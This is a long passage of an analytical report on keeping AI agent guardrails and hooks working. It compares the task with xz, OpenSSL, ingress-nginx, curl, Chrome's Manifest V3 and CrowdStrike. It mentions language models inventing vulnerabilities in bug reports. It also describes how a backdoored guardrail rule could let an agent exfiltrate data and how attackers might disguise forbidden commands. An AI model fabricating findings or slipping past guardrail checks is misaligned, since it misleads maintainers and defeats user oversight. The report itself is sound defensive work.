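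Faster maintenance cannot solve this, because the maintainers in the example already took no time. Users could delay platform updates until a compatible guardrail is out, but they would also miss the platform's security fixes. It would be better for the guardrail to support both formats before the platform switches. This requires advance warning from the platform's developers and enough time for users to install the new guardrail. Supporting both formats is also safer for users who delay platform updates, because a guardrail that supported only the new format would fail on the old platform.

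### Automatic updates and malicious releases

Updating guardrails automatically would shorten H, but it would deliver a malicious release just as quickly. Peruma and colleagues recount that in September 2025 an attacker tricked an npm maintainer into giving up access to an account and published malicious versions of 18 popular libraries. On 31 March 2026, attackers used another compromised account to publish versions of axios, a JavaScript package, that installed a remote-control program. Stronger passwords would not always help, since the xz backdoor came from someone who had patiently earned the maintainer's trust.

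A guardrail would be a good target for such an attack. A hook typically runs with the user's permissions, so a malicious version could copy passwords or let an attacker's commands through while the user believes the agent is under control.

The traditional defence is pinning, or specifying one exact version, such as `1.2.0`. The alternative is a range, such as `^1.2.0`, which lets npm install any later version below 2.0.0. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated both approaches over 12 months of npm releases. As expected, pinning left projects with more outdated and vulnerable packages. Surprisingly, in projects with 498 or more direct and indirect dependencies, pinning the direct ones also increased exposure to malicious updates.

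The reason is that developers can pin only the packages their project names, and those packages may accept a range of versions for their own dependencies. Where possible, npm shares one copy of a package among everything that needs it. If the pinned version is outside the range another package accepts, npm installs a second copy, whose version can still change. A lock file prevents this by recording the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency until someone regenerates the file. Companies that use a guardrail can keep a lock file for their own applications, but the guardrail's maintainers cannot pass theirs on to users who install it as an ordinary dependency.

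A waiting period is a compromise between updating at once and not updating at all. Since July 2025, developers have been able to set a "cooldown" in Dependabot, which makes it wait a set number of days before proposing a new version. In that time, somebody may discover that the release is malicious. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had adopted the cooldown by the end of April 2026, and that most chose seven days. They did not measure how many attacks it stops.

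In the model, a seven-day wait lowers the share of users protected after 30 days from 95% to 90% when H is seven days. That is a small reduction for one fix, but a guardrail with ten urgent fixes a year would add 70 days of delay. Waiting also helps only if someone examines the release during the wait. Researchers and security companies watch a package like axios closely, but a guardrail with 300 users may get no such attention. If all 300 wait a week, they will probably learn nothing from the delay.

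The right delay depends on what the update is for. If the installed guardrail still works, waiting a week for new features does no harm. If a platform change has already disabled it, the user is unprotected until the fix is installed, so someone should read the changes and install it immediately. Either way, the user should run a live denial test before relying on the new version, because ordinary updates also break things. In one study that Mens and Decan cite, 11.7% of dependency updates in a sample of npm packages led to breaking changes. The test won't reveal a malicious release that blocks the test command and steals passwords in the background, so a guardrail that runs on its own should have no access to passwords it doesn't need.

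## OpenSSL, xz and ingress-nginx: critical software with few maintainers

Every fix for a guardrail has to come from its maintainers, and a package often has only one. Zimmermann (2020), in *A first look at an emerging model of community organizations*, examined about 50,000 packages on GitHub, each used by at least two active projects with different owners. Of these, 18% had only one code contributor. About a third belonged to an organisation with at least two public members, and only a third of the rest had two or more people with access to the repository. About 45% of the packages (0.67 × 0.67) therefore depended on one person. GitHub doesn't publish who can approve changes, so Zimmermann counted the people who can be assigned a task, which probably overstates the number of maintainers.

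These were mostly small libraries. But OpenSSL, xz and ingress-nginx, which run on a large share of the world's servers, also had only one or two people doing most of the work.

### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a library that encrypts connections, for example between browsers and websites. On 7 April 2014, the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read private keys and passwords from servers. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) reports that Heartbleed exposed an estimated 24% to 55% of popular websites that used encryption.

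OpenSSL then had two main developers, almost 1,500 unaddressed issues and no policy for handling vulnerabilities. Donations came to about $2,000 a year. Walden writes that the project had no full-time developers, although one team member, Stephen Henson, had no other job and lived on OpenSSL contract work. The foundation that managed the project's money charged $250 an hour for such work. Customers mostly paid for features they wanted, and hardly any contracts covered code review or releases.

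The project was also short of qualified people. In April 2014, the foundation had about $100,000 in signed contracts that it couldn't carry out because no developer was free. About 200 people sent donations in one week after the disclosure, but the total of roughly $9,000 would have paid for only 36 hours of work at the foundation's rate.

Larger sums followed. The Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, which paid for two full-time developers and a code audit, and donations paid for two more developers. By December 2014, the project had fifteen members. Walden estimated the effect on activity by fitting one trend line to the months before Heartbleed and another to the months after it:

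y = α + τD + β₁(t − c) + β₂D(t − c)

Here y is the number of commits in month t, c is April 2014, and D is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. α is the level just before Heartbleed, τ is the jump, and β₂ is the change in slope. Walden estimated α at about 46 commits a month and τ at about 122, with a standard error of 31, so activity more than tripled. The number of people contributing each month rose from about 7 to 21, though 60% of contributors after Heartbleed made just one commit.

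Walden's method cannot separate the effect of the money from the effects of other changes at the time. Heartbleed also brought volunteers and scrutiny, and the project moved its development to GitHub to attract contributors. Even with paid staff, the major clean-up of the code did not begin until February 2015, ten months after the disclosure, because the team first had to recruit people, agree on policies and plan the work.

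The clean-up and the search for flaws improved OpenSSL's security. Before Heartbleed, OpenSSL had about four reported vulnerabilities a year. From 2014 to 2016 it had 91, or about 30 a year, and all but five were in code written before Heartbleed. From 2017 to 2019, the number fell to about seven a year, and they were less severe on average. Walden concludes that a short list of known vulnerabilities may only mean that nobody is looking for more. Similarly, a guardrail may have no reported bypasses only because nobody is looking for them.

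Most of the improvements in OpenSSL's code quality were still in place at the end of 2019. But Caswell, a member of the project, told SecurityWeek some years after Heartbleed that nearly all the initial funding had ended and that stable finances remained a challenge. By then, some organisations were contributing staff time instead.

### How an attacker became a maintainer of xz

xz is a compression program that many Linux systems include. Lasse Collin, who had designed its file format with others, maintained it alone and unpaid. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs from public emails and commits how somebody using the name Jia Tan became his co-maintainer.

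Tan sent a first, harmless patch in October 2021 and more over the following months. In April 2022, a person calling themselves Jigar Kumar complained on the project's mailing list that Tan's work was waiting too long, although Collin had already accepted four of Tan's patches. In May, a second person, Dennis Ens, asked whether the Java version of xz was still maintained. Collin apologised for being slow, wrote that his resources were too limited, and mentioned that Tan had been helping him and might get a bigger role.

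The complaints then became personal. Kumar wrote in June that there would be no progress without a new maintainer and that Collin no longer cared. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and reminded the list that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand over one of the two versions. On 29 June, ten weeks after Kumar's first complaint, Collin described Tan as practically a co-maintainer already.

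Kumar and Ens were probably not real users. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reports that many people believe someone created these accounts to pressure Collin and then abandoned them. At the time, the emails looked like the ordinary rudeness that many maintainers get from impatient users. The attack worked because the complaints were partly true. Collin was slow and overworked, and the one person offering help was competent.

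By the end of 2022, Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 Tan first published a release. Tan also gained control of the places where people might have reported problems. Bug reports went to both maintainers, Tan redirected the alerts from Google's automated testing service, and in January 2024 the project's website moved to an account Tan controlled.

The backdoor appeared in xz version 5.6.0 on 24 February 2024. New accounts then urged Debian, a widely used version of Linux, to adopt the update. Andres Freund privately warned the Linux distributions on 28 March, 33 days after the release, and told the public the next day. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora.

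Nesbitt's *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die* describes a simpler takeover. In 2018, event-stream's author handed the npm package to a volunteer who had asked politely. The volunteer then used a dependency to steal from cryptocurrency wallets. Nesbitt points out that both projects looked healthier during their takeovers than before, because the attackers were doing the neglected work.

Tan contributed to xz for more than two years before adding the backdoor, so a year of steady human commits is a weaker reason to trust a fork than it seems. Commit history can show that someone is willing to do the work, but it is little evidence of their motives.

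Efforts to rescue abandoned packages face the same difficulty. Zimmermann reports that some package registries let a new maintainer take over when the old one stops responding, sometimes after a waiting period. Users then get fixes without changing anything, but a malicious new maintainer can use the same updates to reach everyone who installs them.

### The retirement of ingress-nginx

Kubernetes runs applications across many machines. Its add-on ingress-nginx uses the web server NGINX to direct outside traffic to the right application. About half of cloud native environments relied on ingress-nginx, according to *Ingress NGINX* (2026), a statement by two Kubernetes committees. The figure comes from internal research at Datadog, a monitoring company.

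For years, one or two people developed ingress-nginx after work and at weekends. In 2024, they announced that they would wind it down and build a successor, InGate, with help from others. Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX Retirement* (2025) reports that even this announcement brought no new volunteers to maintain ingress-nginx or write InGate. After further searches for help, Kubernetes announced in November 2025 that it would retire both projects and that fixes for ingress-nginx would end in March 2026.

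By January, the committees had concluded that more maintainers could no longer save ingress-nginx. The program had become popular for its flexibility, which included letting users insert their own NGINX settings. Security experts now consider that feature a serious flaw. OpenSSL's new team had been able to delete hundreds of obsolete files, but removing the risky features from ingress-nginx would have broken it for users who had chosen it for those features. Help may therefore come too late for a project that has been neglected for years.

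Users had about four months to move off ingress-nginx, and no alternative was a drop-in replacement. *ingress nginx retirement experience from end users* (2026), published by CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, describes what three organisations did. At CERN, about 60% of deployments still used ingress-nginx at the end of 2025. CERN told their owners what to switch to and planned to follow up the remaining ones individually. Switching was easy where CERN controlled the configuration but harder where it came from someone else's package. Boeing had some clusters without internet access and others built for customers with their own rules. Some of its teams moved to a system they had already begun to adopt. An unnamed large technology company chose another replacement.

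All three had engineers who could plan such a move, so their experience is probably better than average. CERN also noted that ingress-nginx was in the Kubernetes project's GitHub account but had never had the staffing or maturity of Kubernetes itself. A guardrail in a well-known company's account may be just as poorly staffed.

In *Update on the Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Application Routing add-on* (2025), Microsoft promised to keep providing critical security patches through November 2026 for the version of ingress-nginx it supplied to its own cloud customers, while all other users had to stop using it or accept the risk.

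That risk became concrete on 17 November 2026, when researchers disclosed five flaws in NGINX, each with a working exploit. *It’s NGINX’s turn to cause vulnpocalypse headaches* (Otto, 2026) reports that F5, the company behind NGINX, patched them. But Kubernetes no longer publishes updates for ingress-nginx. Two days after the disclosure, *Kritiske Nginx-hull kan slippe hackere inn i Kubernetes* (Jørgenrud, 2026) quoted a Norwegian consultant, Martin Ehrnst, who feared that many companies had put off moving from ingress-nginx until the last minute and now had vulnerable software without a fix. This is one consultant's impression, but most npm projects also kept packages after their maintainers had left, although the warnings those projects received were far less prominent than the ones about ingress-nginx.

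### AI-written bug reports and the load on curl

AI has added to maintainers' work. KubeFM's *The Sustainability Problem In Kubernetes*, a June 2026 interview with Kubernetes maintainer Davanum Srinivas, covered pressures including burnout and the growing number of automated vulnerability reports. Daniel Stenberg has described this change in detail for curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet. He founded the project almost thirty years ago and estimates that it has thirty billion installations.

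In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), Stenberg wrote that curl received three or four security reports a week. Its security team had seven experienced members, and several of them usually worked on each report, taking between a few hours and several days to assess it. During 2025, the share of reports that identified a real vulnerability fell from more than 15% to less than 5%. At that rate, the team had to read nearly six weeks of reports to find one real vulnerability. Stenberg mainly blamed "AI slop", reports in which a language model had invented the problem.

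Several attempts to stop these reports failed. According to LWN, curl asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. It banned offenders, who could open new accounts, and ridiculed some of them in public. At the end of January 2026, it stopped paying for reports. Since 2019, it had paid a little over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. But *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes Stenberg as saying he knew of more than a hundred good reports that people had written with AI's help.

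In the spring, the quality of the reports changed abruptly. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg writes that curl was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, that almost all involved AI, and that 15% to 16% identified real vulnerabilities. Many of the others identified ordinary bugs. When Stenberg asked on social media whether other projects had noticed the same trend, people from 27 projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, said they had. This informal poll can't show how common the trend is, but it does show that curl was not the only project receiving useful AI reports.

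Better reports made the curl team's work harder, because a real vulnerability needs a patch, a search for when the flaw entered the code, and a public advisory, while the team can close a false report once it has found the mistake. In 2025, with about 3.5 reports a week and 5% of them real, the team had at most 0.18 vulnerabilities a week to fix. With seven reports a week and 15.5% of them real, it has about 1.1. Reports doubled, but the number of vulnerabilities to fix rose roughly sixfold. This matches Stenberg's forecast in *The pressure* that curl would reach thirty published vulnerabilities before the middle of 2026.

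Stenberg is paid to work on curl full-time, mostly through support contracts, and usually spends 50 hours a week on it. By the time of *The pressure*, he was working more than ever, and his wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. He asked companies that use curl to pay for more developers but did not expect them to. He admitted envying projects that had shipped a disastrous bug, because some of them had received money for staff afterwards.

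For part of October 2026, curl received about ten reports a day, according to Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October. The project limited each contributor to two open pull requests because people were submitting AI-written changes that they did not seem to understand. From 26 October, it asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg conceded that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them, but hoped that more people would help with the work.

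A month later, one AI company's scanner showed both the value and the cost of such reports. Volunteers from curl had signed up for a free service by Anthropic that searches open-source code for flaws, and on 5 November it sent them 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Number of claims |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
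| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong report recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it described. Still, 41 of the 45 claims identified something that needed fixing. Most were problems that no user had encountered, and Stenberg wrote that curl might leave the service if its findings remained this trivial. Some of the suggested patches were almost right, but more often a person had to write the fix. Two weeks after the email, eleven of the bugs were still open.

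In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg explains why the team doesn't ignore AI reports. The vulnerabilities are real, they put users at risk whoever finds them, and attackers can use the same tools. A team of seven could barely keep up, and a maintainer working alone, as Collin did, would have had to let most reports wait.

### Few maintainers and agent guardrails

Most hooks are much easier to replace than this older software, because OpenSSL is built into other programs and ingress-nginx carries all the traffic to a company's applications. If a team learns in time that its hook's maintainer is leaving, it can often replace the hook within days.

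Occasional weekend work cannot keep a guardrail working for long. OpenSSL was still supporting a version from 2005 when Heartbleed became public, and one or two volunteers kept ingress-nginx going for years. Claude Code, by contrast, gets about five updates a week. If only one update in fifty broke a particular hook, its maintainer would have to repair it about every ten weeks, often at short notice. A rescue that took ten months to prepare, as OpenSSL's did, would come far too late.

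A guardrail is also less likely than OpenSSL to be rescued. Heartbleed exposed a large part of the web at once, and the library responsible was obvious. When a guardrail stops working, it harms one user at a time, and the user may blame the model or the platform. Guardrails may therefore need funding that is available before a disaster.

AI-generated reports could be even more difficult for guardrail maintainers than for curl's. Stenberg can reject a report if the flaw requires a combination of settings that nobody would use, but a guardrail's maintainer can't dismiss bizarre inputs, because attackers choose them deliberately. Someone with a capable model could send hundreds of ways to disguise a forbidden command, and all of them might be valid. Such reports would at least be useful as training data for a detector, as feedback from LLM Guard's users once was, but each one would mean more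 work for someone maintaining hand-written rules.

Of the three cases, xz is the most relevant to guardrails. A neglected guardrail has the same access to a user's files and commands as a maintained one, and its maintainer is likely to welcome help. A malicious change could be as small as a new rule that exempts one web address from checks, which could let an agent send data there while all other tests still passed. Tan had to hide the xz backdoor in test files, but an exemption could look like a routine fix for a false alarm.

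An attacker would gain less from a backdoor in a small guardrail than from one in a program that runs on millions of servers, but the guardrail's users may include companies whose agents hold valuable passwords. The backdoor could also stay hidden longer than the one in xz, which reached test versions of Linux that many engineers run.

OpenSSL's rules after Heartbleed offer some protection. Since 2017, the project has required at least two approved developers to review every change. If xz had required review by two independent people, Tan would have had to deceive another reviewer as well as Collin. A guardrail with one maintainer cannot follow this rule, but that maintainer can still refuse to let a stranger publish under the existing name. It is safer to archive the project, say so clearly, and let the newcomer continue it as a fork. Users then receive the newcomer's code only if they choose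 to install it. This would leave a great many OpenSSL or ingress-nginx users without updates, but it is a small inconvenience for users of a guardrail they can replace in an afternoon.

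## Chrome, Windows and OpenClaw: platforms that change the interface for security tools

A platform's developers largely decide how much work a guardrail's few maintainers have. When a platform's interface changes, outside developers have to rewrite working code, and some changes remove capabilities that a rewrite can't restore. Google made such a change to the interface that ad blockers use in Chrome. Microsoft started moving security products out of the core of Windows after a faulty update crashed millions of computers in July 2024. OpenClaw changes its plugin interface far more often than either company, and promises in a written policy to give outside developers time to adapt.

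### Chrome's switch from code to declared rules

A browser extension is a small program that a user adds to a browser, and its manifest is a file that lists what the extension may do. Under version 2 of Chrome's manifest, ad blockers used an interface called Web Request. Chromium Blog's *Web Request and Declarative Net Request* (2019) explains that Chrome sent the details of each network request to the extension, and the extension's code returned an instruction to allow, block or change the request. Agent platforms use hooks in much the same way before a tool call.

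Manifest V3, which Google first announced in October 2018, replaced the blocking form of Web Request with Declarative Net Request. An extension now gives Chrome its rules in advance, such as a rule to block every script from a certain address, and Chrome applies them. The extension's code does not run for each request and doesn't need to see what the request contains.

Simeon Vincent, who wrote the post for Google, gave privacy and speed as the reasons. Web Request could expose a user's emails and photos to an extension that only needed to block adverts, and 42% of the malicious extensions found since January 2018 had used it. Web Request also required a process that ran all the time, and passing every request to that process slowed the browser.

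The privacy argument is sound for simple blocking, but the security gain is smaller than one would expect from the 42% figure. Chrome withdrew only the blocking form of Web Request, so an extension with the right permissions can still watch requests. *Work-in-Progress* (2024) converted a set of malicious extensions to Manifest V3, and 154 of them (29.8%) still worked. After the researchers adapted the extensions to the new rules, as attackers might, 290 (56%) could do harm.

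Google also kept the blocking form for extensions that a company's administrators install, because the company's security software may be deeply integrated with Chrome. Evidently some security tools need to run their own code.

### What ad blockers lost

Raymond Hill's popular ad blocker, uBlock Origin, relied on the old interface. For Manifest V3, he wrote a reduced version, uBlock Origin Lite. In *uBlock Origin Lite*, Hill describes the extension as entirely declarative, so it doesn't need to keep its own process running.

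The disadvantage is slower updates. A corrected filter reaches users only with the next version of the extension, according to what appear to be the developer's notes, reposted in the forum thread *New Update uBlock Origin update thread and discussion*. TinFoilHat (2025) adds in *Privacy vs. Profit*, a discussion on a privacy forum, that many filters disappear when the old lists are converted. The extension has since gained some of the features it lacked, such as support for users' own rules.

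Delays matter because websites and advertisers keep changing. Google's *Improving content filtering in Manifest V3* cites AdGuard, another ad blocker, which counted more than 2,600 changes a week to popular filter lists. An extension that publishes new lists once a week is on average about 1,300 changes behind.

Google loosened the limits after developers supplied such figures. In 2019, an extension could declare at most 30,000 rules. Google's *Manifest V2 phase-out begins* (2024) gives the later limits as 330,000 rules shipped with the extension and another 30,000 added after installation. The limit on added rules had been 5,000. AdGuard had found that 5% of its users added custom lists and a quarter of those needed more than 5,000 rules, so the old limit affected about 1.25% of its users.

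The higher limit covers only rules that Google considers safe, mainly those that block or allow a request. Rules that redirect a request are still limited to 5,000, because a dishonest developer could use them to insert paid links. Since 2024, Chrome has also approved updates within minutes if they change only safe rules. A platform could treat guardrail updates the same way, but it would have to classify "allow" rules as unsafe, because they create exemptions from the guardrail.

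*Privacy vs. Profit* (Lukic and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared the Manifest V3 versions of popular ad blockers with their older versions and found no statistically significant loss in the blocking of adverts or trackers. Some of the new versions blocked slightly more trackers. The main sample was 114 websites that carry adverts, tested in ten separate runs. These results do not support the worst predictions about Manifest V3.

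This is good evidence about ordinary browsing, but an average over many websites doesn't show how fast a blocker recovers when one site changes its adverts overnight. It's also less reassuring for guardrails, where the rare difficult case matters most because a single missed command can delete a database.

Counting extensions is a weaker way to measure the loss. Microsoft (2026), which is making the same change in its Edge browser, reports that only 58 extensions with meaningful use still relied on Manifest V2 and that all but three had a Manifest V3 version. Microsoft concludes that the vast majority of extensions moved with no loss of functionality. But uBlock Origin Lite would count as a Manifest V3 version of uBlock Origin, even though its developer says it does less.

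### Checks that need their own code

Some checks are hard to declare in advance. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) describes a defence in which a password manager puts a placeholder into a login form. The real password replaces it only in the outgoing request, and only if the request satisfies the manager's policy. With Manifest V2, the manager can check the request against the policy itself. With Manifest V3, it would have to give the browser the password and the policy and rely on the browser for the check. The researchers kept the older design because the browser would otherwise become a "single point of failure".

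Many guardrails have the same difficulty. A rule against `rm -rf /` is easy to declare, but a rule that stops an agent from sending messages after it has read a password file depends on what the agent did earlier. Unless the platform recorded that history and let rules refer to it, the guardrail would need to run code.

Google phased out Manifest V2 extensions over more than four years. According to Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline*, Chrome's store stopped accepting new public ones in January 2022, Chrome disabled the old ones for all users by July 2025, and the store removed the last of them on 31 August 2026. TechSpot reported that even the remaining workarounds would stop working after Chrome 149. But a long notice period only helps developers whose tools can work under the new interface. Users who wanted the full uBlock Origin had to change browsers. *Agentic AI* (2026) notes that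 Firefox kept the old interface, while Brave builds the blocking engine into the browser and applies the community's filter lists directly.

### Windows after the CrowdStrike failure

Security products on Windows have traditionally installed a driver in the kernel. The driver lets a product detect every program start and every file open, and block either before it happens. The product can start before most malware does, and is hard to switch off even for malware with administrator rights. The drawback is that a fault in the kernel stops the whole computer, whereas a fault in an ordinary program normally stops only that program.

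On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out new detection rules for its Falcon product. According to its root-cause report, published that August, the rules had 21 fields, but the code that read them supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the last field, so the fault stayed hidden. One of the new rules checked that field, so the driver read past the end of its data and Windows crashed.

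CrowdStrike withdrew the rules after 78 minutes. By then they had affected 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Many crashed again at every restart, so staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

The update contained new rules but no new program code. Customers could choose to run an older version of the Falcon program, but CrowdStrike sent new rules to everyone at once. Updating a guardrail's rules separately from its code is also convenient, but the developer needs to test the rules with the code that will read them and should release them to a few users first.

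In November 2024, Microsoft announced that it would let security products work outside the kernel, where a crash would do less damage. In July 2025, it gave selected security companies a private preview of the new interface. Those companies could start building products with it, but the preview didn't block them from the kernel or move their customers' existing products out of it. Finishing the move is difficult because the new interface must report events as early and as completely as a kernel driver can. Otherwise, products will miss attacks they used to stop, even though they crash fewer computers.

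### OpenClaw's promise to plugin developers

An OpenClaw guardrail is usually a plugin that registers a function for the `before_tool_call` hook. OpenClaw's *Compatibility policy and records* sets out how the project should change such interfaces. If the developers wanted to rename `block`, the field a plugin uses to stop a tool call, they would add the new name and keep the old one working through an adapter. Outdated guardrails would still block tool calls, but they would trigger a warning that gives the new name. The developers would also test both names, document the change and announce a migration period, and they could remove the old name only after that period ended.

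A May 2026 version of the documentation applies this promise to hooks but also describes exceptions. OpenClaw called its redesign of voice features "intentionally breaking-clean" and planned to replace the old calls outright. It had also removed an older way to observe tool results. The replacement can rewrite a tool's output before the model reads it, so OpenClaw allows only the plugins it ships to use it. An outside guardrail therefore cannot use the replacement to strip hidden instructions from a web page.

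The policy says removals usually happen in a major release, but it also says OpenClaw "does not ship major releases". For many interfaces, its developers instead check whether any plugins still use the old form. On 22 July 2026, they inspected 426 published plugins that connect OpenClaw to chat services. They deleted 21 fields that no plugin read and kept 22 that at least one did.

Checking whether plugins still use the old interface is better than relying on a date alone, since a deadline can pass before anyone has migrated. But the search covers only the latest published version of each plugin, so it misses companies' private guardrails and old versions that people still run.

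A platform can also keep a field but change its meaning. OpenClaw's *Plugin hooks* explains that the data a plugin receives before an installation still includes `builtinScan`, although OpenClaw no longer runs its built-in scan for dangerous code. The field now always contains an empty result marked "ok", so a guardrail that relies on it will get no error and may approve software that nothing has scanned.

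Another change of meaning made OpenClaw safer. In July 2026, a plugin could choose whether an unanswered approval request ended in "allow" or "deny". By September, according to OpenClaw's *Tool call policy hooks*, such requests always ended in denial. Plugins that specify "allow" still load, but their actions now stop if nobody responds.

OpenClaw drops support for old settings sooner. clawspiral's *OpenClaw v2026.3.28* (2026), from an unofficial news site, reports that this version removed automatic conversions older than two months, so settings in the old format now fail validation. Users at least get an error, but two months is a short time for people who rarely update.

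### What the changes cost APort and PolicyShield

APort is a guardrail plugin that checks OpenClaw's tool calls against policies. According to APort's *Changelog*, the plugin was first released on 18 February 2026, and a version restructured for OpenClaw 2026.2 followed the next day. The old plugin was a function that registered the `before_tool_call` hook, and the new one was an object containing such a function. Although the hook stayed the same, the developers had to write a new entry point, new configuration files and a migration guide, and they kept the old entry point for users of earlier versions.

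On 13 April, APort's developers replaced the part that runs the checks and changed the hook's answers to match the format in OpenClaw's documentation. The format had apparently been wrong for almost eight weeks. The developers do not report whether OpenClaw ignored any denials in that time, but a wrong answer format was enough to disable Patchwork on Claude Code. A later release corrected how APort matched OpenClaw's current tools, such as `message`, to APort's policies.

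PolicyShield, a similar plugin, also had to correct its hooks. According to PolicyShield's *OpenClaw Plugin*, version 0.8 changed them "to match real API", which implies that earlier versions did not match it. Users had to delete the old plugin's folder and install the new plugin. They also had to rename an entry in their settings because PolicyShield had changed its plugin's identifier. Users who missed that step could have run the new plugin without their old settings.

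The Prisma AIRS plugin's *Release Notes* also record a new way of registering hooks. Three plugins are a small sample, and their changelogs don't record how many hours the work took, but the entries show that much of the upkeep had nothing to do with new attacks. Better documentation and a test against the real platform could have prevented some of this work, since some changes to APort and PolicyShield corrected their developers' mistakes about the interface.

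### How often agent frameworks are replaced

A guardrail may also last longer than the framework it was written for. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2026) examined 15 well-known open-source agent frameworks. The oldest, LangChain, dates from October 2022, and eight of the 15 were less than two and a half years old at the time of the study in March 2026.

Microsoft had already replaced two of them, Semantic Kernel and AutoGen. Semantic Kernel appeared in February 2023 and AutoGen in August 2023. In October 2025, 32 and 26 months later, Microsoft released a preview of Agent Framework as the successor to both.

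The creation dates give a rough estimate of how often frameworks are replaced. The 15 frameworks had existed for a combined total of about 32 years by March 2026, counting the two replaced ones only until their replacement. Two replacements in that time is about one per 16 years of a framework's life, so a guardrail that supports five frameworks would lose one about every three years.

The true rate is probably higher, because Zhang and colleagues chose frameworks that were still prominent in 2026, which leaves out those that failed early. The estimate also rests on only two replacements, both made by one company on the same day. A framework can stay in use after its successor appears, so a guardrail's maintainers may have to support both for a while.

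### What a stable guardrail interface needs

Every message between the platform and a guardrail should carry a version number. When a guardrail starts, it would list the versions it supports, and the platform would choose one that it also supports. If they had no version in common, the platform would report an error before the agent did any work. The version number should also change when a field keeps its name but gets a new meaning, as `builtinScan` did.

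The platform then has to support the old version for long enough. In the model of patch uptake used for npm packages, with D the days until a compatible guardrail appears and H the days half of users then take to install it, a share s of users will have it after

t = D + H · log₂(1 / (1 − s))

To cover 95% of users, the platform must support the old format for about D + 4.3H. With D at 14 days and H at seven, that is 44 days. With H at the Maven pace of 85.6 days, it is more than a year. If the platform removed the old format after 60 days, only 31% of these slower users would have a working guardrail.

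The platform should also reject any answer that contains a field it doesn't recognise, and block the action. If Claude Code had done this, Patchwork's developers would have noticed their mistake the first time they ran the tool. OpenClaw already treats unsupported decisions this way in `before_agent_run`, a hook that can stop a run before the model reads the prompt. With strict checking, an old platform could reject an optional field sent by a new guardrail, but the version number solves this because the guardrail will send only what that version allows. Guardrails should be more tolerant of the data they receive, because an extra field that describes a tool call is rarely a reason to stop work.

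Every action the agent can take has to pass through the check. OpenClaw's hook only partly covers the native tools of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A guardrail can block calls to these tools but can't rewrite them, for example to remove a password from a command. Where such gaps are unavoidable, the platform should publish a machine-readable list of them so that a guardrail can warn its users.

New tools are a risk even with full coverage, because a guardrail may have no rule for them. OpenClaw's documentation includes an example policy that lets certain people use a short list of tools and blocks everything else. If OpenClaw renames one of the allowed tools, this policy will block it until someone updates the list. This is inconvenient but much safer than a list of forbidden tools, which would let a renamed tool through.

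Outside developers also need test builds before users get a new version. Google began its final phase-out in Chrome's test channels in June 2024 and extended it to the ordinary version in October. Four months would be too long for an agent platform that publishes several updates a week, but even two days would give maintainers time to run an automated test and read the result. Urgent security fixes would have to be exempt.

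Finally, the platform should publish a conformance test that anyone can run. It would extend the live denial test to every tool route and every possible decision, and the platform's developers would run it before every release. Guardrail developers would also not need to write their own tests, which can be flawed. For example, PolicyShield's recommended test uses the dangerous command `rm -rf /`, as Patchwork's checks do, and its expected result is a polite refusal, which the model could give even if PolicyShield weren't working.

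These measures make work for the platform, and a small project may not be able to do all of them. The conformance test is probably the best one to start with. It catches mistakes in both the platform and the tools, and rerunning old tests will show when an update has broken something.

### Adapters and shared rules

Guardrail developers can use a common format to reduce their dependence on a single interface without waiting for platforms to improve. If ten guardrails each support five platforms separately, somebody has to maintain 50 connections. With a common format, there are 15, one for each guardrail and one for each platform. When a platform changes, one repair to its shared adapter serves all ten guardrails, although an error in that adapter also affects all ten.

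*Introducing any-guardrail*, from Mozilla.ai, describes a library that serves as an adapter on the detector's side. Guardrail models differ in their input and output formats. The library lets a developer call any supported model in the same way and switch models by changing the name. A team whose detector has lost its maintainer could try several replacements in an afternoon.

But detectors with the same interface can still use different definitions of harm. One may check for insults and another for prompt injection, yet both return a field named `valid`. Mozilla.ai acknowledges that guardrail models often perform poorly on a particular company's text, that they can slow an application down, and that adding new ones is an "evergreen problem". Developers also have to connect the library to the agent platform themselves.

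Strathweb's *Introducing AgentGuard* describes a guardrail library whose core contains the rules and does not depend on any framework. A separate package connects the core to Microsoft Agent Framework. If Microsoft replaces that framework, as it did the last two, the library's maintainer will need a new connecting package but can keep the rules.

Adapters can't give every platform the same capabilities. ShieldCortex is a guardrail for several agent platforms. When its check is unavailable, it follows the platform's own policy on Claude Code and OpenClaw, but its plugin for Hermes, another platform, uses its own setting. Even if a company wrote one policy for all three, an outage could block an action on one platform and allow it on another.

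Shared rule formats go further by separating the rules from the program that applies them. Cisco's DefenseClaw uses rules written in Rego, a policy language. Cisco's *Breaking changes* reports that version 6 moved the Rego engine from a separate process into DefenseClaw itself, and that existing rules still worked. Filter lists for ad blockers have lasted through larger changes. EasyList, a community list, works in uBlock Origin, uBlock Origin Lite and Brave, although each applies it differently.

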